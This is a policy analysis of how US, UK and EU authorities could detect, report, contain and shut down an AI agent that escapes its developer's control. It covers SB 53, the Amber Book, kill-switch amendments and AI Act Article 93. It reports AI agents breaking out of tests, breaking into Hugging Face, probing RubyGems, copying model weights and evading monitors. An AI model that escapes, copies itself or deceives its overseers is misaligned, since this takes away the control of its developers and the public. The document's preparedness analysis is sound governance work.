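Companies should also write a control policy that sets out how they will respond to defined scenarios, and build systems that enforce it automatically. They should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. The agencies allow AI systems to carry out these attacks only where a stray action could not harm critical systems, and they leave the question of using AI to test critical systems to future work.

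The second practice concerns people. Companies should agree on indicators and severity scores, give outsiders a way to report an agent's behaviour, and work with independent auditors. They should also run "drills and simulations" of detection, response, recovery and reporting. A company that follows this advice will rehearse its call to the government, but because the advice is for companies, one of its own employees may play the government's part.

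In the *detect* stage, the agencies ask companies to test and secure their monitoring software. An agent that is good at finding weaknesses in a network may also find them in that software.

Johnson reports that for the *respond* stage, the agencies want companies to develop shutdown policies for when to take a model or a test offline. Each company writes and applies its own policy, so it also sets the escalation threshold. A firm racing a competitor to release might set that threshold high. In the *recover* stage, no official has to approve the restart.

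The *report* practices, including notifying the government, are voluntary, like the rest. NIST, NSA and CISA note that some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. For now, each company scores the severity of its own incidents. If a company notifies the government, officials have no agreed way to convert its score into a level on the federal cyber scale, which determines whether the national plan applies.

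### Who must report, and how soon

The reporting duties that bind AI developers come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

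New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (2026), reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If the company in the example made its discovery in December 2026, only California's deadlines would apply.

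It might not owe California a report either. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to model weights, alters them or removes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
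- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An agent that breaks into a stranger's server and injures nobody fits none of the first three. The fourth might apply if the agent had hidden its actions from the company's monitors, but the company could dispute whether the risk was materially higher. The law was written to catch disasters, so it misses many of the smaller control incidents, which are the kind that have happened so far and that officials could learn from.

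The reporting deadlines suit regulators better than emergency responders. Fifteen days gives a developer time to write a careful account, but the first decisions about containment come long before then. California's 24-hour rule is about as fast as the one Ortega proposes, but it applies only after the developer discovers that lives are at risk. California may pass a report on to the federal government, though the law does not require it to.

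The state laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* compares such frameworks with China's four-phase emergency system and finds that the frameworks correspond to two of the phases, prevention and monitoring. On that reading, the laws push companies to prepare before an emergency but leave the response largely to the companies and whichever authorities they call.

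Federal law sets a shorter deadline, but it applies to different organisations. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, covered companies will have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty starts only once CISA has finished a rule setting out the details. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) listed sector-by-sector public meetings on the rule that CISA had planned for March 2026, but Bloomberg Government reported that the funding lapse would prevent the agency from holding them.

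The 2022 law requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. If the escaped agent had entered a power company's network, the power company would have to report the intrusion, assuming the rule was in force and the company had noticed. The agent's developer would have no duty to report under this law unless its own systems had also suffered a substantial incident. CISA would then receive its report from the power company, which would know less about the agent than its developer would.

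### The accord and the proposed investigators

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. An executive order issued the same day introduced the name "super intelligence", but the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition, so the new name gives officials no new authority.

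Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. In an emergency, officials would probably then have a known team to call at each company and an auditor who had already looked at its controls, though neither would have to do what officials asked.

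Johnson reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and private research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents. Critics ask why the companies don't bring in established incident-response firms. One possible reason is that those firms know more about intruders than about models, though responding to a break-out requires knowledge of both.

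A bill in Congress would create a federal body to investigate hacks driven by AI. The Cyber Safety Review Board did roughly the same job for ordinary hacks, examining major incidents until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. A new body with that power could establish what an agent did without relying on the developer's account, and could also examine how well the government responded. In the example, however, it would begin its investigation only after the agent had stopped, or after everyone had accepted that it would not stop.

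### The order that withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on 1 July. The withdrawal is the strongest evidence of federal power over a model, and it involved none of the agencies that lead under the cyber plan.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) discusses the order alongside a second case, in which OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had asked for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. Outsiders cannot easily check how the system works. In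 early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

The episode shows that the executive branch can take a leading commercial model off the market without a new act of Congress, and that a large developer will comply. The OpenAI case suggests that a request may be enough when the company knows an order could follow. Officials who want to stop the public from using a dangerous model now have a precedent and, presumably, documents they can reuse.

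The June order is weaker evidence about what the government could do in an emergency, because export controls govern who may receive a technology. A company that has withdrawn a model from its customers still has the weights on its own servers and may still be running the model in its own tests. The agents that escaped in summer 2026 did so during tests of this kind, so a company could fully comply with an order like the one in June while the agent in the example kept operating. The government would need other legal powers to stop that agent by cutting its electricity or network connection.

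The June order also worked because Anthropic had control of its models and could stop serving them. In a severe control incident, the company would have lost that control. Such an order would not affect copies on other people's machines, and there may be no company able to withdraw an open-weight model.

We also can't tell from the episode how fast the government could act, because the date of an order reveals little about how long officials spent preparing it. The 19 days do show how a mistaken order might harm customers, who would lose a service they may depend on until someone is satisfied that it can return. That risk might make officials hesitate when the evidence is poor, as it usually is in the first hours.

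The officials who handle export controls might also be left out of the response. They work at the Commerce Department, which leads none of the cyber plan's four lines of effort. Commerce could join the coordination group as another responding agency, and it already has a connection through NIST, which is part of the department. But someone would have to remember to invite the export control officials, and an exercise would be an inexpensive way to check whether that happens.

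### Which steps bind anyone

The table takes the steps in roughly the order in which the example would need them.

| Step | Who would take it | On what basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the incident and stop the agent | The developer | Key practices | Voluntary |
| Tell a state government | The developer | California's SB 53; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Binding, for incidents that meet the legal definition |
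| Tell the federal government | The developer | Key practices | Voluntary |
| Rate the severity | Federal officials | The cyber severity scale | Established for cyber incidents; no common score for control incidents |
| Coordinate the agencies | The Cyber Unified Coordination Group | The 2016 directive | Established for significant cyber incidents |
| Warn other possible victims | Most likely CISA | Its lead on asset response | CISA's task, but it depends on what the developer shares |
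| Withdraw the model from customers | The Commerce Department | Export controls | Binding once ordered |
| Order the company to stop a running agent | Nobody named | None in the plan or the practices | No owner |
| Approve a restart | The company's executives | Key practices | Voluntary; no public owner |
| Investigate independently | A proposed federal body | A bill in Congress | No owner yet |

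The government is best organised for the middle of the response, when agencies coordinate with one another. At the start and end, it depends on the developer's goodwill. This could work quite well with a cooperative company. All the frontier developers that signed the accord have reasons to call the government early, including fear of another order like the one in June. The arrangement is most likely to fail when the company disagrees with officials about the danger or is too embarrassed to call.

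The most serious gap is that the government lacks the power to stop a running agent. An administration might stretch an existing statute to do so, but this would take time because lawyers would have to agree on the statute and the company may challenge it. Restarting a system after an incident has had less attention. If responders have contained an agent without finding out how it escaped, switching the system back on could cause a second incident. The company also has a financial interest in declaring the first incident over, because it loses money every day the system is off.

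Responsibility would be least clear for an incident outside the cyber domain. If an AI agent moved money between accounts that it had permission to use, the victims might call a bank regulator, the FBI or the developer, none of which would have a clear reason to invoke the cyber plan. The secretary of homeland security could lead coordination under the 2003 directive, but officials would first have to recognise that scattered odd transactions were part of a single emergency.

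Congress requires CISA to update, maintain and exercise the cyber plan. No comparable requirement seems to cover an AI emergency, so the AI-specific steps in the table are practised only if someone chooses to practise them.

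## What the United Kingdom could do in an AI emergency

Suppose the test agent in the earlier example breaks into a British hospital's network instead of an American firm's server. The British government would have to deal with the effects of a system whose developer and computers are in the United States. It would start with its general crisis arrangements, which cover emergencies from floods to terrorist attacks. In October 2026, its plans for AI agents were still at an early stage.

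### From the hospital to COBR

*The Amber Book* (2025) describes how the UK's central government responds to a crisis of any kind. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, issued the current version in April 2025. The book applies whether or not anyone caused the crisis on purpose, which suits a control incident because officials can start work before they know whether somebody is steering the agent.

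The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as something that causes, or may cause, serious damage to human welfare, to the environment, or to national security through war or terrorism. The words "may cause" allow officials to treat an escaped AI agent as an emergency before it has hurt anyone.

Local organisations deal with most emergencies themselves. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires NHS bodies, councils and the emergency services to assess risks, write emergency plans and share information with one another. Utilities and transport companies have lighter duties, mainly to cooperate. AI developers are in neither group, so the Act doesn't require them to share information with hospitals.

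If the emergency grows, the local bodies form a Strategic Co-ordinating Group, and the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government sends a liaison officer. A duty officer at the ministry also takes reports from local responders day and night. This works well for an emergency in one place. But an AI agent that enters ten hospitals in ten counties may look at first like ten unrelated computer faults, and someone in central government has to notice that they are connected.

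When local bodies can't cope alone, or the effects spread across several sectors, a lead government department takes charge. This is usually the department responsible for the affected policy area. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to critical financial services. The lead department gathers information, writes a plan for the particular emergency, arranges scientific advice and briefs the public.

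In the most serious crises, ministers agree on a collective response at COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. A permanent COBR Unit monitors for incidents around the clock and assesses their severity. The Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on whether to call a meeting. Teams of officials then handle policy, information and operations, and a scientific advisory group can join them.

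The thresholds for convening COBR include national consequences, effects that cascade across sectors or borders, and a problem beyond the lead department's capacity. They also include "a rare and/or unique event" that differs substantially from what planners had assumed. The first serious control incident would almost certainly meet that threshold, giving officials grounds to convene COBR early. But the thresholds are only indicative, and because they concern effects on the country, they don't help an official decide whether a developer's report of strange behaviour in a test is serious enough to alert a minister immediately.

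### Which department would lead

In the hospital example, the health department is the obvious choice to lead. If the agent also starts moving money, the Treasury also has a reason to lead. If officials suspect terrorists of directing the agent, the Home Office leads the immediate response. All of this could happen within one afternoon.

Under the Amber Book, the Cabinet Office recommends a lead department to the prime minister's office when the main consequence of an emergency changes quickly and no department clearly leads. Until someone confirms the choice, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response and leads it where necessary. The government's example is a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder. An AI model acting against its developers' intent would probably fall under the same rule, so Britain has a better answer than the United States to who takes charge in the first few hours.

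It is harder to say who would take over from the Cabinet Office, because responsibility for AI seems to have moved between departments during 2026, the same year the agents escaped. In February the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the register of AI risks, which made it the natural lead for a malfunctioning model. By September the BBC described the Cabinet Office as leading the government's work on AI safety. Kanishka Narayan answered Parliament's questions on loss of control as a junior DSIT minister in March, but in October he was making statements from the Cabinet Office as minister for AI.

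One advantage of the move is that the Cabinet Office already runs COBR. But a lead department also needs experts, contacts in the affected industry and lawyers who know the relevant statutes. If the Cabinet Office both leads and coordinates, it will have to borrow many of these from elsewhere during a crisis.

### The emergency powers

According to the appendices to the UK government's Amber Book, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers who lack a power they need make temporary laws called emergency regulations. These can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, as long as the need is urgent and the measure is necessary and proportionate. In principle, ministers could use them to order a data centre in Britain to shut down a model, even if no ordinary statute allowed it.

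The procedure has several steps:

1. The lead department and its lawyers establish that existing powers are insufficient and that there is no time to pass a normal law.
2. Its minister agrees to consider emergency powers, and officials alert the government's legal drafters and the Privy Council Office.
3. Officials from the relevant departments and the devolved governments work out what the regulations should do.
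4. COBR agrees the wording, and the legal drafters review it. Ministers consult the devolved governments of any nation the regulations cover, unless there is no time.
5. The King makes the order in Council, or a senior minister makes it where the Act allows.
6. The government puts the regulations before Parliament as soon as it reasonably can. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. They end after 30 days in any case, though ministers can renew them.

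The lead department is involved in nearly every step, so a dispute over who leads would also delay the regulations. Drafting them would take much of the remaining time, but officials could do that before any emergency. Once the regulations are made, someone would still have to get the order to the data centre's night staff.

The Act's definition of an emergency could also exclude some AI incidents. It clearly covers an agent that disables hospitals, because that threatens human welfare. But it covers damage to national security only when the damage comes from war or terrorism, so it might not cover an agent that copies secrets from a defence network and does no other harm. Government lawyers might find a way round this, but they would have to do so during the emergency.

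Emergency regulations also have little practical force abroad. In the example, they could require every hospital to disconnect from an infected supplier, but the agent would keep running in an American data centre. The government treats these powers as a last resort and tells local planners not to assume it will use them.

### What ministers told Parliament

In February 2026 ministers received two written questions about loss of control, including one on whether the next National Risk Register, the government's public list of the risks it plans for, would cover such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, that a separate analysis of medium and long-term challenges also covered AI, and that DSIT's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. He didn't say whether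 the national register would add them.

"Chronic" is a reasonable label for AI's gradual effects on work or public trust, but a poor one for an AI agent in a hospital network. That is closer to what the Amber Book calls a rapid-onset crisis, which leaves little time to consider options. Jarvis explained that the national register contains the scenarios the government considers most appropriate for emergency preparedness. A scenario that appears only in one department's register is less likely to reach the hospitals, councils and utilities that would have to respond. Adding loss of control to a later edition of the national register would give them a scenario to plan for, though they would still need to know which department to call.

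The other question was more directly about which mechanisms coordinate preparedness for loss of control across government. Narayan (2026), in a written answer also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in March by describing research. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was studying how models might evade human control and how prone they are to misbehave. Through the Alignment Project, a funding consortium, it was also supporting up to £27 million of work on making AI systems follow human goals. Narayan added that the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps.

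All of this may help prevent an incident, and AISI's researchers would be useful advisers during one. But Narayan named no committee, plan or official responsible for coordination. The omission is weak evidence that none existed, because the written answer was short, but naming one, if it existed, would have been the easiest way to answer the question.

### The argument over a shutdown power

Parliament was already working on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which could have filled part of the gap. It would update Britain's rules on the security of essential services and the digital systems behind them. Companies would have to give notice of significant cyber incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72, according to Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation*. The bill would also let the government direct regulators or operators to take proportionate action against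 urgent threats.

Ministers could probably use such a direction to make a power company disconnect an agent from its network. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament could scrutinise these directions even when national security required redactions. The minister said yes, but Spencer thought the minister had said "something slightly different" in a later letter.

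It was less clear whether the bill applied to AI developers. In August, Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment purely to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots and the language models behind them.

By early June, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed a much more explicit power. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Labour and Conservative members, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. It didn't get into the bill, and in August the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones put a very similar clause to the House of Lords.

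UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains his version. A minister could order a shutdown only with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of important network and information systems.
- An AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

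The second condition avoids the problem of the hijacked agent because ministers don't have to establish whether a person was behind it. Ministers would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and companies could ask the High Court to cancel or change any action ministers took to enforce the rules.

The clause would require data centre operators and AI providers to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown and set up secure channels for receiving the order. They would also have to hold regular emergency exercises to make sure an order "can be received safely and implemented". After a shutdown, they couldn't restart until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. People who broke these rules could go to prison for up to two years.

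These details address some of the weaknesses of emergency regulations. Ministers can already make temporary laws in an emergency, but the switch has to be installed and the night staff trained beforehand. The clause would also give the government a say in the restart, which company executives decide in the United States. The duty to hold exercises falls on companies, not officials.

The clause would have worked poorly in a case like the break-outs of summer 2026. A minister could have shut down an individual AI system only if many people in Britain, or providers of essential services, had access to it. An agent that a company was still testing wouldn't have met that condition, so the minister would have had to order the whole data centre to close, stopping every other customer's work there. Passing the clause would also only have authorised ministers to write regulations, and they couldn't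 have ordered any shutdown under it until they had written them.

On 11 September 2026 the government opposed the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the BBC's report and adds that the government's opposition made the clause unlikely to become law. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026) also interprets the statement as opposition to any new last-resort power for the state.

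Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would "do little to protect you". He expects superintelligent systems built in the United States to overwhelm Britain anyway. Others supported the power but thought it insufficient. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. MPs had already rejected a step towards this in June, when they voted by 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on digital sovereignty, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

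The Cabinet Office's reply is right about the hospital example, where the agent runs in America, but it is much weaker when the agent runs in a British data centre or when a British power company has given a failing model control of its equipment. A government order could stop those systems, whatever happened to copies abroad. The reply also covers only blocking access to models. Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted a power to shut down the machines as well, and the government has published little reasoning about that.

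A stronger objection is that closing a large data centre over a false alarm might cut off hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the incident. That would be a good reason for a narrower power, perhaps one that lets ministers stop a single system, even while a company is still testing it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposed power to direct companies might allow this.

### The measures of October 2026

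On 12 October, a month after the refusal, Narayan told Parliament that the government would, among other measures, "establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). It would have to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain the danger and support those affected. This is close to what a control incident needs, and it goes well beyond the research programmes he had described in March.

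In October the government was still planning the capability, so there was nothing yet to test. Narayan said in the same statement that the government was "taking the first steps" and "developing our plans". The statement came from the Cabinet Office, which was working with the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. He did not name a head for the capability or give a budget, number of staff or opening date. He also did not mention any power to give orders or any exercise.

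The government wanted something new because a major incident involving agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are set up to handle, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In an incident like that, a specialist team would help most if it could act before COBR has met. Someone would have to decide in advance what the team may do without asking ministers, and this is probably the most important detail still missing.

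Britain could draw on AISI to build an emergency response. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and tests some frontier models before release. In October its scientists were evaluating several new ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so they might know something about an escaped model before its developer reports the escape. But their access depends on the companies' cooperation, and according to Narayan, ministers had spent the previous weeks working with the developers and the US government to keep it. AISI also gets access only when models are nearly ready for release, and an agent may escape from a test much earlier in development.

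The government is also making its own systems harder to break into. In two pilot programmes, government experts used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments, and the government is extending the work. This would give an AI agent fewer ways into government systems, but the pilots did not protect private companies' servers.

The government also decided to change the cyber bill. Narayan wanted to look at how organisations could identify and report near-misses, and how investigators could learn from AI incidents. The bill's definition of an incident at a data centre already included events that could have had a significant impact. In August Baroness Neville-Jones had proposed removing those words, which would have excluded many of the near-misses ministers now wanted to hear about.

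On 19 October ministers put forward a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Officials can't use it in an emergency yet, because a consultation with industry and further regulations would have to follow. The government also planned to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance. These include the United States, where the main American developers are based, but the restriction might slow the response if an agent's next victim were in Japan.

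In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) is more critical of the clause. She reads it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make developers test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company uses its model.

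If that reading is right, the new clause has an odd gap. In the example, the hospital has never bought anything from the developer whose agent broke into it, so ministers gain no power over the company through that hospital's network. In practice, a large developer probably supplies some essential service in Britain and would come within the law that way, but a small one might not.

The powers Smith lists help officials check a developer's controls before an emergency and learn afterwards why those controls failed. None of these powers lets officials order a running agent to stop, so Britain would be better able to investigate an incident than to end one.

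Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had about one day to examine it. She also worries that Britain, which has no general-purpose AI developer of its own, could lose quick access to the best models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. Access also matters for security because defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do.

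Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the bill was still going through Parliament after the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

### A Cabinet committee and an international compact

In a speech on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

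The government already had an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance that reports to the prime minister. Unlike a taskforce, a committee of ministers can settle disputes between departments. It could decide now which department leads on a control incident and what the specialist capability may order. The committee's value depends on what it settles beforehand, because under the Amber Book, decisions in an acute emergency would still go to COBR.

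Burnham's larger proposal is an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. Burnham indicated that such principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill.

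A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended that order of events. He warned that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). This is a serious concern about rules that apply to every release, but it is less convincing as an argument against emergency powers, which a developer might never encounter. Britain can also lose access without passing any law, as the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

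The compact could help in the hospital example if its disclosure rules required an American developer to warn the British government as soon as it lost track of an agent. But the four subjects announced so far don't include how a government should respond when another asks it to switch off a model. Until governments agree on that, a British minister whose hospitals are under attack from an agent in an American data centre can disconnect the hospitals and call the developer and the American government, whose officials have no clearly assigned power to stop the agent either.

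## What the European Union could do in an AI emergency

A minister in an EU country would have one advantage over a British minister, because EU law requires developers of frontier models, including American companies, to report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can fine those that don't. But the regulators who receive these reports are not the officials who manage the EU's response to floods, epidemics and cyberattacks, and the two groups would have to work together within hours in an AI emergency.

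Suppose an American developer discovers that an agent has copied the weights of one of its models, and that the copies are running on servers in the Netherlands and Poland. The company already sells access to this model in Europe. As far as anyone knows, the copies haven't harmed anybody yet.

### What the developer must report

The AI Act of 2024 covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it still applies to providers based outside the EU. The heaviest duties began on 2 August 2025 and fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's rough equivalent of frontier models.

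Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

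The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm. According to DLA Piper (2025), an AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Two copies that have harmed nobody don't clearly meet any of these conditions. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn about this kind of case. A developer can see that its weights have gone but probably can't see what the copies do afterwards. If it has to wait for confirmed harm, it may report only once the harm is severe and irreversible. Gomez and Machado would make the loss of weights, or of the developer's control, an immediate trigger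 for telling other countries. They also tested the legal definitions on real incidents and found that some, such as a breach of fundamental rights, may be impractical to apply under time pressure.

Several small events may also add up to a large one. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents for assuming that one AI system fails once, with a simple chain from cause to effect. That guidance covers "high-risk" AI systems, a different category, but the same problem would arise if the Dutch and Polish copies worked together and each did something that looked minor.

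### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly fills the gap. Developers may use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, and most of the relevant ones have signed it. Those that haven't must show compliance in some other way. The code sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from when the company learns that its model played a part:

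| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the incident continues, the company updates its report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's end.

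The five-day deadline applies to the copied weights, so the company could comply with the code and still not tell Brussels until Saturday. Five days is much shorter than the 15 that California usually allows, but long for an incident that may become irreversible within hours. The code reserves its shortest deadline for irreversible damage that has already happened. It allows more than twice as long for reporting lost weights, which may be the one case in which an early report could still prevent such damage.

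The code is more useful for planning ahead. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code asks developers to define levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models will reach that level. Authorities could use those estimates to prepare a response before they need one.

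### What the Commission may demand

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. Four articles matter most in an emergency:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
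- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that refuses. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The July amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left all four articles unchanged.

A request under Article 93 has force because a refusal can lead to a fine. On paper, the Commission could request a recall on the day it heard about the copies. According to the text reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), the Commission needs an evaluation that raised serious concerns before it can request measures to reduce a risk, but a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand is optional.

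The recall would do little about them because, like the American order of June 2026, it would only stop the developer from offering the model to customers. Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the companies that own the servers. A fine would come even later, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

The July amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI *systems*, such as chatbots or agents, when the same company builds both the system and its underlying model. The Office can inspect and seal business premises in the EU. It can also use powers from EU product-safety law, including the power to make a company render a product inoperable, which is the closest thing in the AI Act to a shutdown order.

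But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce the Act's rules for AI systems. Most of those rules concern high-risk systems and won't apply until December 2027 or later. The procedure is also designed for ordinary supervision. If the Polish authority suspected a breach and asked the AI Office to step in, the office would have up to four months to say that it intended to act or explain why it wouldn't.

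A scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act sooner. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons, and the Commission can then use its powers. The panel would be most useful when a developer plays down a danger that outside researchers can see. In the example, though, the developer would probably know about the copies well before the panel did.

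### How the AI Office responded to the break-outs

The AI Office faced an early test in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The Commission's powers would not take effect until 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

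OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), it didn't report two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest.

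The researchers published their account in September, about four months after the event. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act's vague wording allows. If so, the AI Office can't count on hearing about smaller incidents that might warn it of a larger one. It does have other sources, including the secure channels the Commission announced in July for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

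The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the July amendments on AI systems, a company may decline a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. If the August requests work the same way, the AI Office began by using its mildest power, requesting information, in a form that companies could decline.

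OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

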